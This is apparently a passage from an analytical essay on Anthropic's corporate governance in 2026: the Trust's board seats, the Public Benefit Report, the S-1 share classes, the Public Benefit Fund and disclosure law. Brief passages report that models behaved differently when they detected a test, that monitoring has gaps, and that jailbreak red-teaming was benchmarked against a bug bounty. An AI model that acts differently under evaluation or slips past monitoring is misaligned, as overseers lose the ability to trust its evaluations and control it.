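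That assumes Daniela Amodei held a seat belonging to the common stockholders. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay believed the Trust had gained control of her seat in November 2024 and left her in it. If she was still in a Trust seat in 2026, Liddell may have been in one of the others.

Readers can easily mistake the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board for its use of that right. The right took effect in November 2024, but by then Anthropic had announced only one director as the Trust's choice, in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Hastings followed in May 2025. Anthropic first stated that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board" in April 2026, about 17 months after the right took effect, when Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

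Finding a good director can take months, and the trustees may have been content with the existing board, so the delay alone is not evidence of a weak Trust. But if one of the directors attributed to the Trust was a co-founder it had left in place, counting the Trust's seats overstates how many independent directors it had appointed.

The majority ended when Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, little more than five weeks after the announcement. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the Trust determines four of the seven directors. The Trust does have the right to fill four seats, but as of 7 October it had filled at most three of the six that were occupied.

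With one seat empty, the three directors attributed to the Trust could have tied with the other three. Under the certificate, the chief executive can break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. On most questions, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in such a tie until the trustees filled the vacancy.

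## Reading and testing the 2026 documents

In October 2026 Anthropic published a Public Benefit Report, which reports on its mission to the public, and an S-1, which describes its business to investors. Some of the most useful evidence on the mission is in the S-1.

### The five pillars and their evidence

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, the web page that introduces the first document, divides the charter purpose into five pillars:

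- Pillar 1: researchers have solved the technical problems of AI safety, so developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
- Pillar 2: AI developers everywhere follow safe practices, backed by industry norms and by law.
- Pillar 3: democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace.
- Pillar 4: AI brings unprecedented economic growth, which lets every person pursue a good life.
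- Pillar 5: AI's benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere.

The pillars are goals, but Anthropic words them as present facts, so a hurried reader could take them for claims of success. Pillar 1, for example, is headed "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives one section the opposite title, ending in "Not Solved". Anthropic concedes in the foreword that it can reach some of the goals only with the help of other people, organisations and governments.

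The choice of pillars also involves political judgment. Pillar 3 assumes that humanity is better off if democracies lead in AI, which many people would accept but some governments would not. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, raised a related worry with Ortutay. She said people in a Silicon Valley bubble really think they are working for the good of humanity, but someone inside it might not ask the right questions about measuring public benefit. Delaware law leaves those questions to the board, so Anthropic did not have to consult anyone outside the company.

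Much of the evidence in the foreword concerns uses of Claude. Anthropic reports that the model designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target. Designing them is an early step in drug design and usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Security researchers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

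These claims are specific enough for partners to confirm or dispute, but most describe only the step before a benefit. A faster Ebola report helps patients only if health workers act on it sooner, and a software flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. In Burkina Faso, Claude turned clinic registers into dashboards for the International Rescue Committee. The dashboards showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is still investigating the gap, so Claude has helped find a problem but has not yet improved anyone's care.

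Anthropic also cites a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Claude users are a poor sample of everyone the company's conduct affects, because many people who lose work to Claude may not use it.

### Pillar 1 against the four-part test

A Delaware benefit statement needs objectives, standards, facts based on those standards and an assessment. In the foreword, Anthropic promises something close to this: a definition of success and "concrete proof" of progress. Pillar 1 is a good example to work through because Anthropic has published other documents on the same subject.

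The pillar sets an objective but not a standard, because it doesn't specify what result in 2026 would count as progress. Readers also have no earlier edition of the report in which to check whether Anthropic chose its measures before it knew the results.

Anthropic has dated safety goals in a separate document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in February 2026 the company set a goal of having an internal red-teaming method by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method would focus on chemical and biological weapons, and it had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and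 recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

This goal has all four parts. The objective is to stay ahead of sophisticated attackers, the standard is the bounty hunters' combined findings, the facts come from the comparison, and the assessment is that Anthropic met the goal, though Anthropic made that assessment itself. The goal also covered chemical weapons, while the bounties in the comparison targeted the safeguards against biological ones. Readers can see this difference because Anthropic keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or changed.

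One goal about jailbreaks covers only a small part of Pillar 1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on the danger of a model acting against its developers' intentions, while the Public Benefit Report has three pages on Pillar 1. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed a severe and pervasive problem of this kind in its models, but lists as a limitation that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. After the previous Risk Report, it also updated its risk thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Even if it had good reasons, a threshold that changes between reports is a weaker standard than a fixed one.

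The S-1 contains the clearest admissions of unfinished work. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, highlights three warnings: Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may lose visibility over its own processes because Claude writes most of its code. Companies have a strong reason to be frank in an S-1 because investors can sue over a material omission. The 2027 Public Benefit Report could quantify the second warning by giving the share of deployments Anthropic monitored each year.

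### Whether anyone outside checked the report

On the report's web page, Anthropic mentions its duties as a PBC but does not call the report its section 366 statement. The report could serve as one if it has the required contents and Anthropic gives it to stockholders. Anthropic could also send them a separate, unpublished document.

The contents page lists no auditor's opinion. The nearest thing to an outside view is a closing commentary of at most two pages from the Trust. However, the Trust elects directors to the board whose record the report covers, and a commentary cannot replace a check of the figures.

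Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust may request an external review of the August Risk Report but had not done so. He wants it to request one next time at the latest. Such a review would give readers firmer evidence on Pillar 1.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

In the S-1, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to money |
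|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company set up by the seven co-founders (the Founder LLC) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

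The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders could therefore elect their candidate to an ordinary board seat even if every other voter opposed the candidate. Because the share has no financial value, the founders can give away the 80% of their wealth they have pledged without losing this vote. Rijo found two further agreements among the S-1's exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by charities. The charities cannot revoke these agreements.

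Anthropic writes on the S-1's cover that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board. That is formally true, but Ortutay describes an important limit on the Trust's power to choose them. The Trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and the other stockholders elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and Ortutay reports that the founders are likely to control the committee. In early October the Trust could fill four seats, according to loops, who mentioned no such condition. Under the new structure, the Trust therefore appears to have lost sole control of the seat that decides a split board.

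Suppose the trustees wanted a seventh director who would vote to delay a risky model, and the founders objected. The committee could block the appointment, but the founders could not install their own candidate without a nomination from the Trust. A director already in the seat would stay. If the seat were empty, the board could split three to three. Dario Amodei would then have the deciding vote, provided the new charter kept the September version's tie-break.

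The founders' voting majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such a company must have an independent audit committee, but it does not need a majority of independent directors, nor does it have to leave executive pay and the choice of board candidates to independent directors. These exemptions are optional. If Anthropic used the one for choosing board candidates, the founders could dominate the committee that decides on the seventh seat.

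### The Trust Agreement and the ways around the Trust

The S-1 apparently ended the secrecy that Stein-Perlman and loops had complained about. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, so anyone can now look up the terms for changing the Trust. The exhibits also include an investors' rights agreement. Rijo does not list a Voting Agreement by that name, though there is a stockholders' agreement that may serve the same purpose.

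Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, as SEC rules allow for confidential details that are not material. The blacked-out parts include the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding. Without those targets, outsiders can't tell how much money might depend on a decision to release a model quickly.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Overruling it may be one of the "limited matters" on which Class E stock votes. Rijo adds that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor. This arrangement eases the older fear that big investors would override the trustees, but it gives power to people whose jobs and wealth depend on the company. Employees might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, or they might worry that a delay would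 lower the value of their own shares.

The Trust would gain power if enough founders left. Mowshowitz expects that it would then run Anthropic, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The trust's membership supports his point. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024, and the later appointees come mostly from national security, law and economics. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports the latest appointment, which brought the number of trustees back to five.

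Bilanz wrote before the listing that the Trust can stop company decisions, but loops found a weaker power in the September certificate. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot decide everyday matters, would have to remove directors they disagreed with, and might not be able to remove a majority.

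### What Anthropic tells investors about its mission

Anthropic warns buyers on the S-1's cover that its governance structure is "novel" and refers them to related risk factors. It also mentions its balancing duty as a PBC, which is a risk for investors because directors may lawfully accept lower profits. Gadinis cites a July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery contrasts this duty with the "sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" in an ordinary corporation. The passages he quotes confirm that a PBC's directors must balance interests, but they don't settle how much weight each one gets.

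The founders' letter in the S-1 gives the example of Anthropic holding back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Mowshowitz still thinks the company plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. That plan could worsen the loss of visibility that Anthropic warns about in the same document.

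Kreps also expects competition to test the mission. She asked Ortutay whether Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider some of their guardrails as they face more Chinese open-source models that answer almost anything. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would be hard to meet if the company lost customers.

### The filings that follow a listing

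Anthropic must now file several kinds of report with the SEC:

- An annual report, Form 10-K, with audited accounts and risk factors. If Anthropic's financial year is the calendar year, the first is due by the end of March 2027.
- A quarterly report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the year.
- A report on Form 8-K, usually within four business days of certain events, such as a director's departure or an amendment to the charter.
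- A proxy statement before each annual meeting of stockholders, with details of the directors, executive pay and large shareholdings.

These rules would have helped earlier researchers, who paid Delaware for copies of the charter and worked out the board's membership by elimination. They help less with the Trust, because Form 8-K has no item specifically for a trustee's departure.

These filings don't have to show whether Anthropic benefits humanity. Companies usually have to disclose information that matters to investors. If a Claude model harmed people without materially affecting Anthropic's finances or legal position, the company might not have to mention it. The SEC does not guarantee that an S-1 is accurate, and auditors examine the company's accounts but don't assess whether it is fulfilling its mission.

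The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and attributes an $80 billion "loss" to the revaluation of notes as the share price rose. Readers can check both views against the next set of accounts, but they have no such shared measure for a dispute over the long-term benefit of humanity.

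Gadinis told Ortutay that the listing would still bring out "a lot more information", because many people would ask questions and Anthropic would want investors' trust. This seems right for subjects that investors care about. But he argues in his article that companies often suppress their failures, and his examples include two listed companies, Enron and Lehman Brothers. He rates Anthropic highly for writing rules and explaining its decisions, and sees monitoring as its main weakness. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three ways for staff to report safety concerns, one of them anonymous. These may help managers learn of a failure, but the public would still depend on the company to disclose it.

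### The Public Benefit Fund files no public return

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that will hold some of its shares and spend money on its mission. The company commits 5% of its shares in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), subject to stockholder approval. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first addition could come at $2.25 trillion.

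The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a 501(c)(3), the usual kind of tax-exempt charity in the US, so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic mentions helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts as one possible cause.

A charity of this size would have to file Form 990 every year. An LLC with a single owner normally doesn't have to, because the tax authorities treat it as part of its parent, and the parent's own return is confidential. Anthropic's published accounts may include some totals for the fund, but they don't have to list each grant. Nonprofits that receive money from the fund will file their own returns, which usually leave out donors' names.

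Charities must also keep their assets for charitable purposes, while an LLC's owner can generally change its plans unless the LLC's agreement prevents it. Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations. Outsiders could check this only if Anthropic published the fund's spending, which the LLC form allows.

### Who must receive each document

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies regardless of a company's legal form or whether its shares are publicly traded. Its strictest requirements cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model above that threshold, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can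 seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Some documents may fall under more than one heading. For example, Anthropic could use material from a Risk Report to meet some of SB 53's requirements, and a false claim in a voluntary report could still violate securities law if it misled investors.

| Document | Source of the duty | Who receives it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit statement | PBC law | Stockholders | Stockholders, through the courts |
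| S-1 and its exhibits | Securities law | The public | The SEC; investors |
| Annual, quarterly and event reports; proxy statement | Securities law | The public | The SEC; investors in some cases |
| Safety framework and model transparency reports | SB 53 | The public | California's attorney general |
| Critical safety incident reports | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | California's attorney general |
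| Public Benefit Report | Voluntary, unless it doubles as the benefit statement | The public | No dedicated enforcer |
| Risk Report and safety roadmap | Anthropic's own policy | The public, with redactions in the Risk Report | No dedicated enforcer; the Trust can request a review of the Risk Report |
| List of the Public Benefit Fund's grants | None | Nobody, unless Anthropic publishes one | Nobody |
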